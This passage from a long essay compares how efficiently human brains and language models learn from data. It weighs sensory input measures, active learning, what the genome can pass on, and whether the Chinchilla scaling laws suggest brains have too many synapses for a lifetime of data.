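| Bits a person can act on | 4 billion | 40,000 |
| Fixations, at one token each | 5 billion | 33,000 |
| Fixations, at a thousand tokens each | 5 trillion | 33 |
| Raw bytes from the eyes | 1,700 trillion | 0.1 |
| Language model's training text | 30 trillion | 0.03 |

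The brain's ratio of connections to data falls to the language model's level only if data is counted in raw bytes. Even at a thousand tokens per fixation, the brain has about a thousand times as many connections per token as the model. LeCun's argument therefore depends on whether raw bytes are a good measure of what a learner can use.

### What redundant input is worth

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen calls the raw rate of sensory input meaningless because most of what reaches the senses is predictable, as when someone sits in a room staring at a computer screen. Lex Fridman raised a similar objection when he interviewed LeCun, saying that language is already highly compressed, so a byte of text holds more information than a byte of video. LeCun accepts that video is redundant, but he argues that self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting one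 part of its input from another, needs redundancy to work.

LeCun is right that a learner needs some redundancy. In a stream of random bits, no part helps to predict any other, so there is nothing to learn except the bits themselves. A film of a falling ball is redundant in a useful way. Each frame limits what the next one can show, so a learner can discover gravity from it. A film of a blank wall is even more redundant, but a learner gets nothing new from it after the first few seconds. An hour of raw footage takes up the same number of bytes in all three cases, so byte count is a poor guide to how much a child can learn.

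LeCun's own research is another reason to doubt the byte count. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that learning from video has proved much harder than learning from text. A system that tries to predict every pixel wastes effort on details nobody could predict, such as the texture of a carpet not yet in view. He wants systems to discard such details and predict only a simplified description of the scene. If that is the right way to learn from video, a good learner would ignore most of the bytes in his calculation.

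Machines also have plenty of video. According to TeamDay, people upload 10¹⁴ bytes of it to YouTube every half hour, which is as much as LeCun's four-year-old has ever seen. LeCun says that the video models at his new company, AMI, can already tell when something physically impossible happens on screen, but a four-year-old can do much more. Even if we accept his count and treat every byte as data, the child learns far more than a machine does from the same amount of video, so the child is still the more data-efficient learner.

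A child who is blind from birth misses most of the raw data that LeCun counts. The two auditory nerves have about 30,000 fibres each, so at his ten bytes a second per fibre they carry 0.6 megabytes a second, or 3% of his original figure for the eyes. Touch adds more, but not enough to make up the difference. If intelligence depended on the number of bytes, blindness should cause severe intellectual disability, but it does not.

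Branwen says it isn't, and that blind and deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, although they do much worse on language tasks. Branwen cites no study for this, and the remark about language treats two different conditions as one. Deaf children are the ones at risk, mainly when they have little access to any language in their early years. Those whose parents sign to them learn to sign at about the age when other children learn to speak. This is a further problem for the byte count, because deafness removes only a few per cent of the raw data and blindness removes most of it, yet deafness is the greater danger to learning a language.

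The test suggests that a much narrower channel can carry most of what a child needs from vision. It doesn't show that the senses contribute little, because a blind child learns about the shapes and movements of objects through touch and sound, and evolution may supply some of what sight would otherwise teach. Zheng and Meister similarly argue that, because people take in at most a few bits a second from a scene, a computer can give blind people most of what matters by describing nearby objects and people in ordinary speech. Such a device was already practical in 2018.

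Branwen's reply is therefore stronger than LeCun's count, although it doesn't establish how many tokens a fixation is worth. Anything from one to a thousand seems possible, which gives the brain between 33 and 33,000 synapses per token. Even 33 is far more connections per token than any current language model has.

### Choosing what to learn from

People may also get more out of each data point because they choose what to look at and ask about. Suppose a child wants to find, to the nearest millimetre, how far a one-metre plank can stick out over the edge of a table before it tips. Trying random positions would take about a thousand attempts. Trying the middle of the remaining range each time would take ten, because each attempt rules out half the possibilities. In theory, choosing data well can exponentially reduce the amount a learner needs, and Branwen grants that this alone could account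 for the whole gap.

Looking for rare things brings a more modest gain. In ordinary text a few words and topics are very common and most are rare, so a model that reads whatever comes next may go through millions of sentences before it reaches a particular fact. A person who wants to know the fact, however, can ask. Statisticians do something similar with importance sampling, drawing more examples from the cases that matter most than would occur naturally.

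Children's conversations have some of this quality. Frank notes that adults simplify their speech for children and respond to what they say, while a language model's training text was mostly written for someone else and doesn't respond to the model. Feng and colleagues found signs that such differences matter. When they trained small models on the transcripts of individual families, some families' speech produced better models than others for reasons beyond its quantity, including how varied the language was and how the speakers interacted. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* describes a framework in which language researchers go further, proposing that children learn language faster than AI mainly because of how they learn, and less because of how much they hear. According to ScienceBlog, one part of the framework is that children seek out the most informative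 experiences.

The plank example assumes that the learner knows which attempt would be most useful, and Branwen doubts that children do. They often explore a new game almost at random, where an adult would learn faster by planning, and they may watch the same video hundreds of times. Branwen's mother remembers weeks of *Mario Brothers* in which the young player jumped into the first pit over and over to hear the sound it made, when an ideal explorer would have moved on after a few jumps.

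A child may still learn something new from a second or third viewing of a video. At ten bits a second, the child takes in only about 3,000 bits from a five-minute video that contains millions. The brain may also replay the day's events during sleep, which would let it learn more than once from the same experience. But by the hundredth viewing of the same video, there can be little left to learn. Repeat viewings still add to a child's total fixations and raw bytes, so both counts overstate how much varied experience the child has had.

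## Whether evolution supplies the missing data

A newborn's brain already has its main regions connected to the eyes, ears and muscles, and evolution shaped those connections over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a language model starts with random weights. Counting a person's words or glances only from birth leaves out whatever evolution supplied. If genes pass on a lot of knowledge, people draw on far more data than one lifetime contains, and the data gap between brains and language models is smaller than it looks.

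The main problem with this explanation is that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while storing the strengths of the brain's synapses would take about 59,000 gigabytes. Genes therefore can't pass on a trained brain, though they might pass on something that makes training much quicker.

### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used evolution to explain the data gap, which he called a genuine puzzle. He tentatively suggested that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, falls somewhere between human evolution and human learning. People get many of their basic assumptions about the world from evolution, while a model has to get them from text. He placed a model's ability to learn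 from its prompt between people's long-term and short-term learning.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder, had made a similar comparison in October 2025 in *AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with Patel. He called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for a process that nobody knows how to run. As an example of what real evolution achieves, he cited the zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth. Patel replied that evolution gives people an algorithm for finding knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, which the genome has no room for.

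Karpathy largely agreed, but he thought pretraining also builds something like that algorithm. A model that learns to predict the internet picks up a huge number of facts and also develops circuits for reasoning and adapting to new problems. If so, only some of the training tokens stand in for evolution. The rest supply more facts than any one person knows, so that part of the data gap between people and models needs no special explanation.

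### The size of the genome

DNA is written in four chemical letters, so each letter takes two bits. The human genome has about three billion letters, which makes six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) gives the size as three gigabytes, apparently by allowing a byte per letter. The error doesn't affect its argument that the genome is much too small to store the parameters of a large model. The table compares the genome's size with that of three things it might have to list.

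| What the genome would have to list | Bits | Compared with the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses, at 4.7 bits each | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | about 80,000 times larger |
| The neuron at the other end of each synapse, at 37 bits each | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 600,000 times larger |
| A trillion-parameter language model, at 3.6 bits per weight | 3.6 × 10¹² | 600 times larger |

The figure of 37 bits comes from the neuroscientist Anthony Zador's *A critique of pure learning* (2019). Picking out one neuron among a hundred billion takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. Zador concluded that the genome is at least six orders of magnitude too small to specify every connection, which is slightly more than his numbers support. The 37-bit figure is also too high, because most connections are local. But even by the lowest estimate in the table, the genome is tens of thousands of times too small, and it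 has to describe the rest of the body as well.

Very small animals don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a complete table of which neuron connects to which has about 90,000 entries. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, enough to store that table two thousand times, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. The human genome is only about thirty times larger than the worm's, but the human brain has tens of billions of neurons.

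The genome's share of a person's knowledge could be tiny or substantial, depending on how much people learn. If every synapse were full of useful information, which is unlikely, genes would supply only a thousandth of a per cent of what a brain knows. But Zheng and Meister estimate that a person acquires at most about 30 billion bits in a century, and the genome's six billion bits are a fifth of that.

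### What genes can pass on

A short rule can describe a very large structure. If every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, they form a grid, and the rule is the same length for a hundred neurons or a hundred billion. Real brains use richer rules. Growing nerve fibres find their targets partly by recognising molecules on the surface of other cells, and much of the cortex seems to repeat a similar local circuit. Zador points out that the visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring, though they do different jobs.

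Genes can also specify how synapses change with experience, when each part of the brain matures, and what counts as a reward. Hunger, pain and curiosity take little information to specify but can direct a lifetime of learning. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Agent57, a game-playing program, as evidence that such signals matter. Agent57 received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a set of Atari games, including some that earlier programs had failed at because points were so rare. The novelty reward made these games learnable, but the program still needed tens of billions of frames of play.

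Zador argues more broadly that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. A colt walks within hours, a squirrel jumps between trees within months, and spiders hunt from birth. These animals have had too little experience to learn these skills from scratch with any known method. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on deer mice, because it separated genes from upbringing. Closely related species dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species dig like their biological parents.

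Animals often inherit a general tendency, and experience fills in the details. In Zador's example, a fruit-eating animal could evolve an urge to look for trees but would have to learn where the local groves are. Monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer to look at faces when they first see them, but have to learn to recognise individuals. Young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, and form a new one in each new place.

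People inherit fewer finished skills than most animals, and human infants are helpless for far longer than colts. Zador accepts that humans are an outlier and attributes this to a tradeoff. An animal born competent survives and breeds sooner, but one that learns can eventually perform better, especially if its surroundings change within its lifetime. That suggests evolution gave people more ability to learn and fewer finished skills, so examples like the zebra probably overstate how much a person knows at birth.

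### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Zador called the mismatch between genome and brain the "genomic bottleneck", and suggested that it might be useful. A genome too small to list every connection can keep only wiring patterns that work in many situations, which would make its small size a form of regularisation. As evidence that a larger genome could have evolved, he noted that the marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times the size of ours. This is weak evidence, because much of the lungfish's extra DNA consists of repeated sequences that add little information.

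Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They gave every neuron in an ordinary network a binary label. A much smaller network, which represented the genome, took the labels of two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produced all the weights of the large network.

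The researchers alternated between training the two networks. For handwritten digits, they trained the large network on 10,000 images, adjusted the small one to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it could, and then used the small one to generate a new large network. After 500 rounds, they tested the newly generated large network without further training. A network with random weights would classify about 10% of the images correctly in either image task below.

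| Task | Compression | Score before any further training | Score of the ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92 times | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | about 3,500 times | close to the trained score | – |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 4.9 times | close to the trained score | – |

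These results show that a small set of rules can produce a large network that works from the start. But the compression is far less than a brain would need, which is at least 80,000-fold. Classifying digits is also so easy that a network with no hidden layer and only 7,850 parameters gets about 92% of them right, so most of the 636,010 weights in the large network were unnecessary.

Compression could go further in bigger networks. Telling a thousand neurons apart takes labels of ten binary digits, and the cortex's 16 billion neurons would need only 34, so the smallest possible genome grows very slowly with the size of the brain. But a brain that has to know more at birth needs more rules, and the experiments don't show how many. Shuvaev and colleagues also let the small network learn directly from the trained weights. Real evolution can't do this, because animals don't pass what they learn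 into their genes.

When training continued on the photographs, the compressed networks started with a higher score but then improved no faster than networks that had reached the same score from random weights. This is the most important finding for the data gap because, if brains work the same way, inheritance saves only the data needed to reach the starting point.

Other results suggest that inherited structure can sometimes help with new tasks. A network that started with weights for recognising digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights. But weights for the colour photographs cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 epochs to one, and a genome 92 times smaller worked as well as copying all the weights. When Shuvaev and colleagues passed on only the network's first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy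 in 3.2 epochs, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Passing on only the last two layers slowed learning. The network therefore benefited from inheriting general features such as edges, but not from inheriting knowledge of particular objects.

The simulated cheetah showed a similar benefit. Ordinary training often produced odd ways of moving, such as sliding along upside down, but with the compressed networks the cheetah ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the compressed networks adapted much faster than direct copies, which first had to unlearn the odd movements.

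Later results on learning itself are more encouraging. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated evolution in networks and found that it gave them structure that sped up learning, although the journal's assessment called the evidence incomplete. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that compressed recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in as input, did as well on two small tasks as networks trained directly, and needed less extra capacity as the tasks got harder. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) uses evolution to search for a small set of learning rules instead of weights. That may be closer to what the human genome does, since people are born with few finished skills.

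### Skills too recent for evolution

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks evolution explains only some of people's data efficiency. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that there was a strong case for evolution's role in vision, hearing and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for many millions of years. He thought evolution probably didn't explain how people learn language, mathematics and programming. He argued that if people learn quickly and reliably in a field that didn't exist until recently, they may simply have better machine learning.

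The timing supports him. Writing is about 5,000 years old, or roughly 200 generations, and most people's ancestors couldn't read until the last few generations. Programming has existed for about three generations. Natural selection has had no time to build circuits for either. Language is a weaker example, because people have probably been speaking for at least a hundred thousand years.

Driving is a mixed case because evolution and childhood have both already trained a new driver's visual system. Sutskever cited Yann LeCun's remark that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but he also remembered that at five, having seen little beyond his parents' house, he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes the driving lessons as the last small step after nearly two decades of training.

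In a reply to that post, Steven Byrnes, who writes about brain-like AI, objected that no existing algorithm could do the same. If one could, a company could let a program spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then give it 30 hours of driving lessons. This is a fair test because it includes the 18 years of experience as well as the lessons. But the program would still lack the inherited part of human vision, so it could fail for that reason and not only because its algorithm is worse.

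New skills can also depend heavily on old ones. In an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), which the same post describes, people finished a simple video game in under two minutes. Players took more than twenty minutes when the researchers disguised the objects so that ladders and dangers were no longer recognizable. Evolution could not have prepared anyone for video games, but players used what they already knew about objects and falling. Some of that knowledge may be innate, but some of it, such as the fact that keys open doors, has to be learned.

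Reading and programming also draw on vision, speech and planning. People designed alphabets and programming languages for human learners, and the versions that were too hard to learn tended to disappear. Culture thus made these skills easier to learn, which partly made up for the short time evolution had to adapt brains to them. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) argues that once people could pass on what they learned, culture accumulated information far faster than evolution had.

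Sutskever's argument therefore rules out inherited knowledge of programming, but not an inherited way of learning that happens to suit programming. A better learning algorithm would have to come from the genes. Rules for changing synapses could fit in a few kilobytes, so the genome has room for them.

### How much of the gap inheritance could close

The case for inheritance is strongest for the early stages of vision. A thousand different detectors with 100 weights each, at 4.7 bits per weight, take up about 60 kilobytes, less than a ten-thousandth of the genome. A wiring rule could then repeat them across the whole visual field, so a person wouldn't have to learn each copy separately from experience. Knowledge of what the world looks like takes up much more space. Stable Diffusion's weights, at about three billion bits, would fill half the genome. Genes could plausibly supply most of what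 a person needs to detect edges, follow movement and keep their balance, but little of what they need to recognise an object such as a teapot.

For language, the genome is too small to make up the difference by storing knowledge. At four bits per token, its six billion bits equal 1.5 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what DeepSeek-V3 trained on. The part unique to humans is far smaller. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that people are genetically close to other primates and that researchers have found no major mutation that accounts for human intelligence. About 35 million single letters differ between the human and chimpanzee genomes, and roughly half of those changes happened on the human side. Recording the place and content of each change takes about ten bits, so the human changes come to around 20 megabytes, and most of them probably have no effect on the brain.

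A small inheritance could still save a lot of data if it made children look for the right patterns, such as words that refer to objects or sentences with a nested structure. Nobody has measured how much. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* summarises an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026) which suggests that simple preparation may help language models a little. They first trained a model on 160 million tokens of patterns generated by simple random rules, with no real text. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. A language model is trained on at least 30,000 times as many words as a well-read 20-year-old has encountered, so this kind of preparation would have to be thousands of times more effective to close the gap. Children also can't inherit the vocabulary of English, because any baby can learn any language.

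Genes can help people read, do mathematics and program only through abilities that evolved earlier and general learning mechanisms. The comparison with evolution is also weaker here because pretraining should already have given the model its equivalent of an inheritance. Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that AI companies still need hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules for each new skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. The difference is smaller for minor adjustments than for whole skills, since models can pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in their prompt. Neither the genome nor the size of the pretraining data explains the difference that remains.

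## What scaling laws say about the balance of parameters and data

Genes can't hold trillions of tokens' worth of knowledge, so a person still has to learn with about 10,000 synapses for every fixation. Whether that is sensible depends on how much a learner gains from an extra parameter compared with extra data. Researchers have measured this for language models, because a poor choice can waste millions of dollars of computing. The resulting scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its number of parameters and amount of training data. If the best-known of these formulas applied to brains, most of a person's synapses would be close to useless.

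### The Chinchilla law

Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so the total compute C for a model with N parameters and D training tokens is about 6ND. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Researchers call the combination of N and D with the lowest loss compute-optimal.

In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan concluded that most of any extra compute should go into bigger models. With ten times the compute, their formula implied a model 5.5 times as large trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, but all three trained on about 300 billion tokens.

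Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the advice by training more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments they fixed the compute and varied the size of the model. The loss was lowest at a middle size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones used up the compute after too little text. They also fitted a formula to the results:

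L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.69, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The next term, the parameter term, is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the last, the data term, is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The formula uses natural logarithms, so a loss of 1 equals about 1.44 bits.

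Doubling the number of parameters cuts the parameter term by about 21%, and doubling the text cuts the data term by about 18%. Because the two terms shrink at similar rates, it is best to increase parameters and text together. With 100 times more compute, the best model has roughly ten times as many parameters and trains on roughly ten times as much text. In the experiments with fixed compute, the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

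Hoffmann and colleagues checked this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% of the answers right and Gopher got 60.0%. By the formula, the avoidable loss (the part above 1.69) is about 0.25 for Chinchilla and 0.30 for Gopher, so a small difference in loss can accompany a clear difference in ability.

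### What later work corrected

The 2020 advice seems to have gone wrong because of the learning rate, the size of the steps that training takes. Developers start with small steps, increase them during a warm-up period and then shrink them towards the end. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team had shrunk the steps on the wrong schedule. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) found that this had little effect on the best split between parameters and data, and that the warm-up mattered more. It was too long for the smaller models, which made them appear to need more text than they did. With settings tuned separately for each size of model, the results agreed closely with Chinchilla.

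The Chinchilla formula had a mistake of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The published constants imply that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the ratio of 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues found by other methods and used for Chinchilla itself. Hoffmann's team confirmed the cause. Their fitting program had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, so the errors looked small and the program stopped before it reached the best fit. The corrected formula, which does give a ratio of about 20, is:

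L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

The ratio of 20 is imprecise. Besiroglu and colleagues found that, for training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the data fit any ratio between 4 and 40. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) used another method to re-read the same chart. It confirmed that parameters and data should grow together, but found the uncertainty to be more than forty times larger than Hoffmann and colleagues had reported. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that three ways of counting the original models' parameters differed by up to 15%, but all gave a best ratio of about 20.

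The formula has less support than the ratio. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that it generally fits worse than a neural network that learns the relationship from the same kind of data, and argues that it has no theoretical basis. Any prediction about a brain depends on the formula's shape far from the optimum, because a brain has nowhere near 20 data points per parameter.

### The brain in the formula

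Suppose a brain were a transformer with 10¹⁴ parameters and each of its 10¹⁰ fixations counted as one token. The parameter term, 406.4/N^0.34, would be about 406.4/58,000, or about 0.007. The data term, 410.7/D^0.28, would be about 410.7/630, or about 0.65. The avoidable loss would then be about 0.66, and 99% of it would come from the shortage of data.

By the 6ND rule, this training would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model with 2.2 × 10¹¹ parameters on 4.5 × 10¹² tokens. The parameter term would rise to 0.06, but the data term would fall to 0.12, and the avoidable loss would be about 0.17. The brain-shaped network would typically assign the correct token about half the probability that a perfect model assigns it, and the balanced network would assign it about 84%.

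According to the formula, doubling the brain's data would lower the loss by 0.115, nearly 80 times as much as doubling its synapses (about 0.0015). To reach 20 data points per parameter, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would need 200,000 lifetimes of fixations.

Other estimates of the constants give different results. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 models on different data, with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and fitted the same formula to them.

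| Constants | Brain: parameter term | Brain: data term | Brain: avoidable loss | Same compute at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, as published | 0.007 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Chinchilla, corrected | 0.007 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Fit to the 47 models | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

The brain does worse than the balanced model in every row, by a factor of more than four with the corrected constants but only 1.5 with the constants from the 47 models. Sardana and colleagues warn that the formula was not flexible enough to fit their smallest models, so the last row is not necessarily more reliable than the others. For transformers, the finding that the brain does worse is fairly stable, but the size of the gap depends on the constants used.

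### Whether the formula applies to brains

The formula comes from models much smaller than a brain. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered trained models with 57 million to 16 billion parameters on 245 million to 318 billion tokens. Ten billion data points is well inside the range of tokens, but 10¹⁴ parameters is about 6,000 times as many as the largest model had.

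A brain's ratio of data to parameters is even further outside the range of the recovered runs. Five of those runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of the larger models in this group had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues couldn't explain why. The formula fitted the five runs so badly that the researchers left them out of their main estimate. A brain, with one fixation for every 10,000 synapses, has thousands of times less data per parameter than these runs. If the formula already fails at 0.4 tokens per parameter, an ordinary transformer with a brain's proportions would probably do worse than the example suggests. People still learn well, which is some evidence that brains learn differently from these transformers.

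The models in these experiments saw each token only once, so training on more text also meant taking more steps of gradient descent. The data term therefore combines the loss from having too little information with the loss from stopping too early. A learner that goes over the same experience several times can take more steps without new data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the formula to cover this by replacing D in the data term with D + ηD′, where D′ is the number of repeated or reworded tokens and η, between 0 and 1, is how much each is worth compared with a fresh one.

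Suppose, for illustration, that a brain replays each fixation ten times and that each replay counts as half a fresh fixation. The brain then has the equivalent of 6 × 10¹⁰ data points instead of 10¹⁰, and the data term falls from 0.65 to 0.39. The replays would take ten times as much compute as the original experience, but this may be worthwhile for a learner that is short of data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied training with a fixed amount of data and found that, with strong enough regularisation, extra parameters help much more than the Chinchilla formula implies.

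Besiroglu and colleagues mention a DeepSeek finding that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality text. If children learn more per data point than models learn from web pages, the best balance for a child would also shift towards more parameters. Nobody has shown a shift nearly large enough to make 10,000 synapses per fixation compute-optimal.

### What counts as one data point

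A more basic problem is that the ratio of data to parameters depends on the unit of data. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defended the human brain as a rough yardstick for the cost of advanced AI. In the discussion, a reader cited an earlier scaling law, in which the best ratio was about one token per parameter, and asked whether a network with 10¹⁵ parameters would need 10¹⁵ data points. The reply was that the ratio had no special meaning, because the researchers could just as well have defined a data point as a passage of about a thousand tokens.

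The Chinchilla formula has the same feature. If D counts passages of a thousand tokens instead of single tokens, the constant 410.7 becomes about 59, the exponent stays at 0.28, and the predictions don't change. But the rule of 20 tokens per parameter becomes 50 parameters per passage. By this rule, a brain with 10,000 synapses per fixation has 200,000 times too many parameters if a fixation counts as a token, and only 200 times too many if it counts as a passage.

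Parameters have the same problem. Schaeffer and colleagues multiplied all the parameter counts in the Chinchilla data by constants ranging from a thousandth to a thousand. The exponents hardly changed, but the best ratio of parameters to data did. The best number of synapses per fixation therefore depends on whether a synapse is worth ten weights or a tenth of one, even if brains and transformers follow scaling laws of exactly the same form.

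The comparison is still meaningful, because we can apply the formula once we choose how many tokens a fixation counts as. If it counts as a thousand, a lifetime contains 10¹³ tokens and the brain's avoidable loss falls to about 0.10. If the brain also has to process each token separately, as a transformer does, its compute rises to 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a balanced model with that much compute would reach an avoidable loss of 0.06. The brain would still be unbalanced, but much less so.

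A brain may not need separate compute for each token, because it processes a whole glance at once. If its compute stays at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it needs about 130 tokens' worth of data per fixation to match the balanced model's loss of 0.17. Anywhere from one to a thousand tokens per fixation seems possible. The claim that brains waste most of their synapses therefore depends heavily on how many tokens a fixation is worth, which nobody has measured.

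### Whether the brain is too big

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI on LessWrong, argued that Chinchilla scaling suggests the human brain is too big for the data of one lifetime, so making it bigger would help little. He also pointed out that whales and elephants, whose bodies have room for much larger brains, have roughly similar numbers of neurons and synapses to humans.

Replies to Cannell raised the two problems above. A law for transformers may not describe brains at all, and nobody knows how to convert neurons and years of life into parameters and tokens, even to within a factor of ten. Another reply was that, under the law, extra neurons would still help, though less than extra data. This is true, since the parameter term keeps shrinking as N grows. But doubling the brain's synapses would remove only about 0.2% of its avoidable loss, so if the formula did apply, Cannell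 would be right for practical purposes.

Cannell had earlier given a good reason to doubt that the Chinchilla scaling law applies to brains. Commenting on Nardo (2022), *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, he wrote that the law's main effect should be to "undermine confidence in the generality" of scaling laws, because people do better than language models at language tasks with orders of magnitude less data. If the law doesn't generalize to brains, it can hardly show that they are too big.

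Nardo saw the same fact as a sign that language models waste data. If people can learn from so much less, a better algorithm might let models do so too. A reader objected that knowing an improvement is possible is very different from knowing how to make it, and that research can stall for a long time while people look for the right idea.

The brain's high ratio of parameters to data has two possible explanations. The brain may follow much the same scaling law as a transformer but be far from the optimum, because data was scarce and evolution could add only synapses. Or it may follow a different law, in which data matters less and each extra synapse improves performance more.

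Some facts about human brains fit the view that they are far from the optimum. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that larger brains go with higher intelligence, but the effect is surprisingly small. People can also recover from losing a great deal of brain tissue, even a whole hemisphere removed by surgery, if it happens early enough. Similarly, the formula predicts that halving the synapses of a learner short of data would raise its loss by only about 0.002. The match is loose, however, because people who lose a hemisphere usually have lasting problems with movement and vision on one side.

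A comparison with mice suggests that brains follow a different scaling law from neural networks. A mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons as a person. Given the data of a human lifetime, a network a thousandth the size of a human brain would have an avoidable loss of 0.73, compared with 0.66 for a network the size of the whole brain. That difference seems far too small to separate a mouse from a person, although the gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla was about as small. The visual areas of primates' brains also kept growing as primates evolved, although small monkeys probably see about as much in a day as people do. If extra synapses had been nearly useless, natural selection should have worked against them because of the energy they use.

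A modest change to the scaling law would remove the brain's disadvantage. If the constant 410.7 stayed the same and the data exponent rose from 0.28 to 0.34, the brain's avoidable loss would fall to 0.17, the same as the balanced model's. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to look for training methods that raise the exponents. Selection pressure for such methods may have been stronger in evolution than in AI development, where for years developers were short of compute and had plenty of text.

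*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that designs as different as convolutional networks and transformers have very similar exponents, and that training on images as well as text has not changed them much, so a brain's exponent might not be much better either. But the data exponents in the table's three fits range from 0.24 to 0.37, with the other constants shifting to compensate, so the measurements aren't precise enough to rule out a difference of 0.06.

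Both explanations are probably partly right. People's success with so little data is hard to explain if their brains learn exactly as a transformer does in a single pass. But even a learner with a better scaling law would be limited to the data of one lifetime, and could have more synapses than would be ideal if data were not limited.

### Why animals and companies choose differently

The compute-optimal split between parameters and data is the best choice when training compute is the only constraint and data is unlimited. Animals and AI companies both face other constraints, which push them away from this split in opposite directions.

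To learn from twice as much experience before adulthood, an animal would need either a childhood twice as long, with a higher risk of dying before it reproduces, or senses that take in useful information twice as fast. Extra synapses need energy, and the human brain already uses about a fifth of what the body burns at rest, but a well-fed animal can supply it. It therefore makes sense for evolution to add synapses far beyond the compute-optimal number, until the benefit of one more no longer outweighs the energy it uses.

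Even the Chinchilla formula partly supports giving a data-poor learner many parameters. At 20 data points per parameter, a learner with 10¹⁰ fixations should have only 500 million parameters, and its avoidable loss would be 1.10. With a trillion parameters, the loss would be 0.68, and with 100 trillion, the number of synapses in a human brain, it would fall only to 0.66. The formula can explain why a brain should have thousands of times more synapses than 20 data points per parameter would allow, but not the last hundredfold increase. Those extra synapses would be worth their energy only if small reductions in loss mattered a great deal, or if extra parameters helped more than they do in single-pass training.

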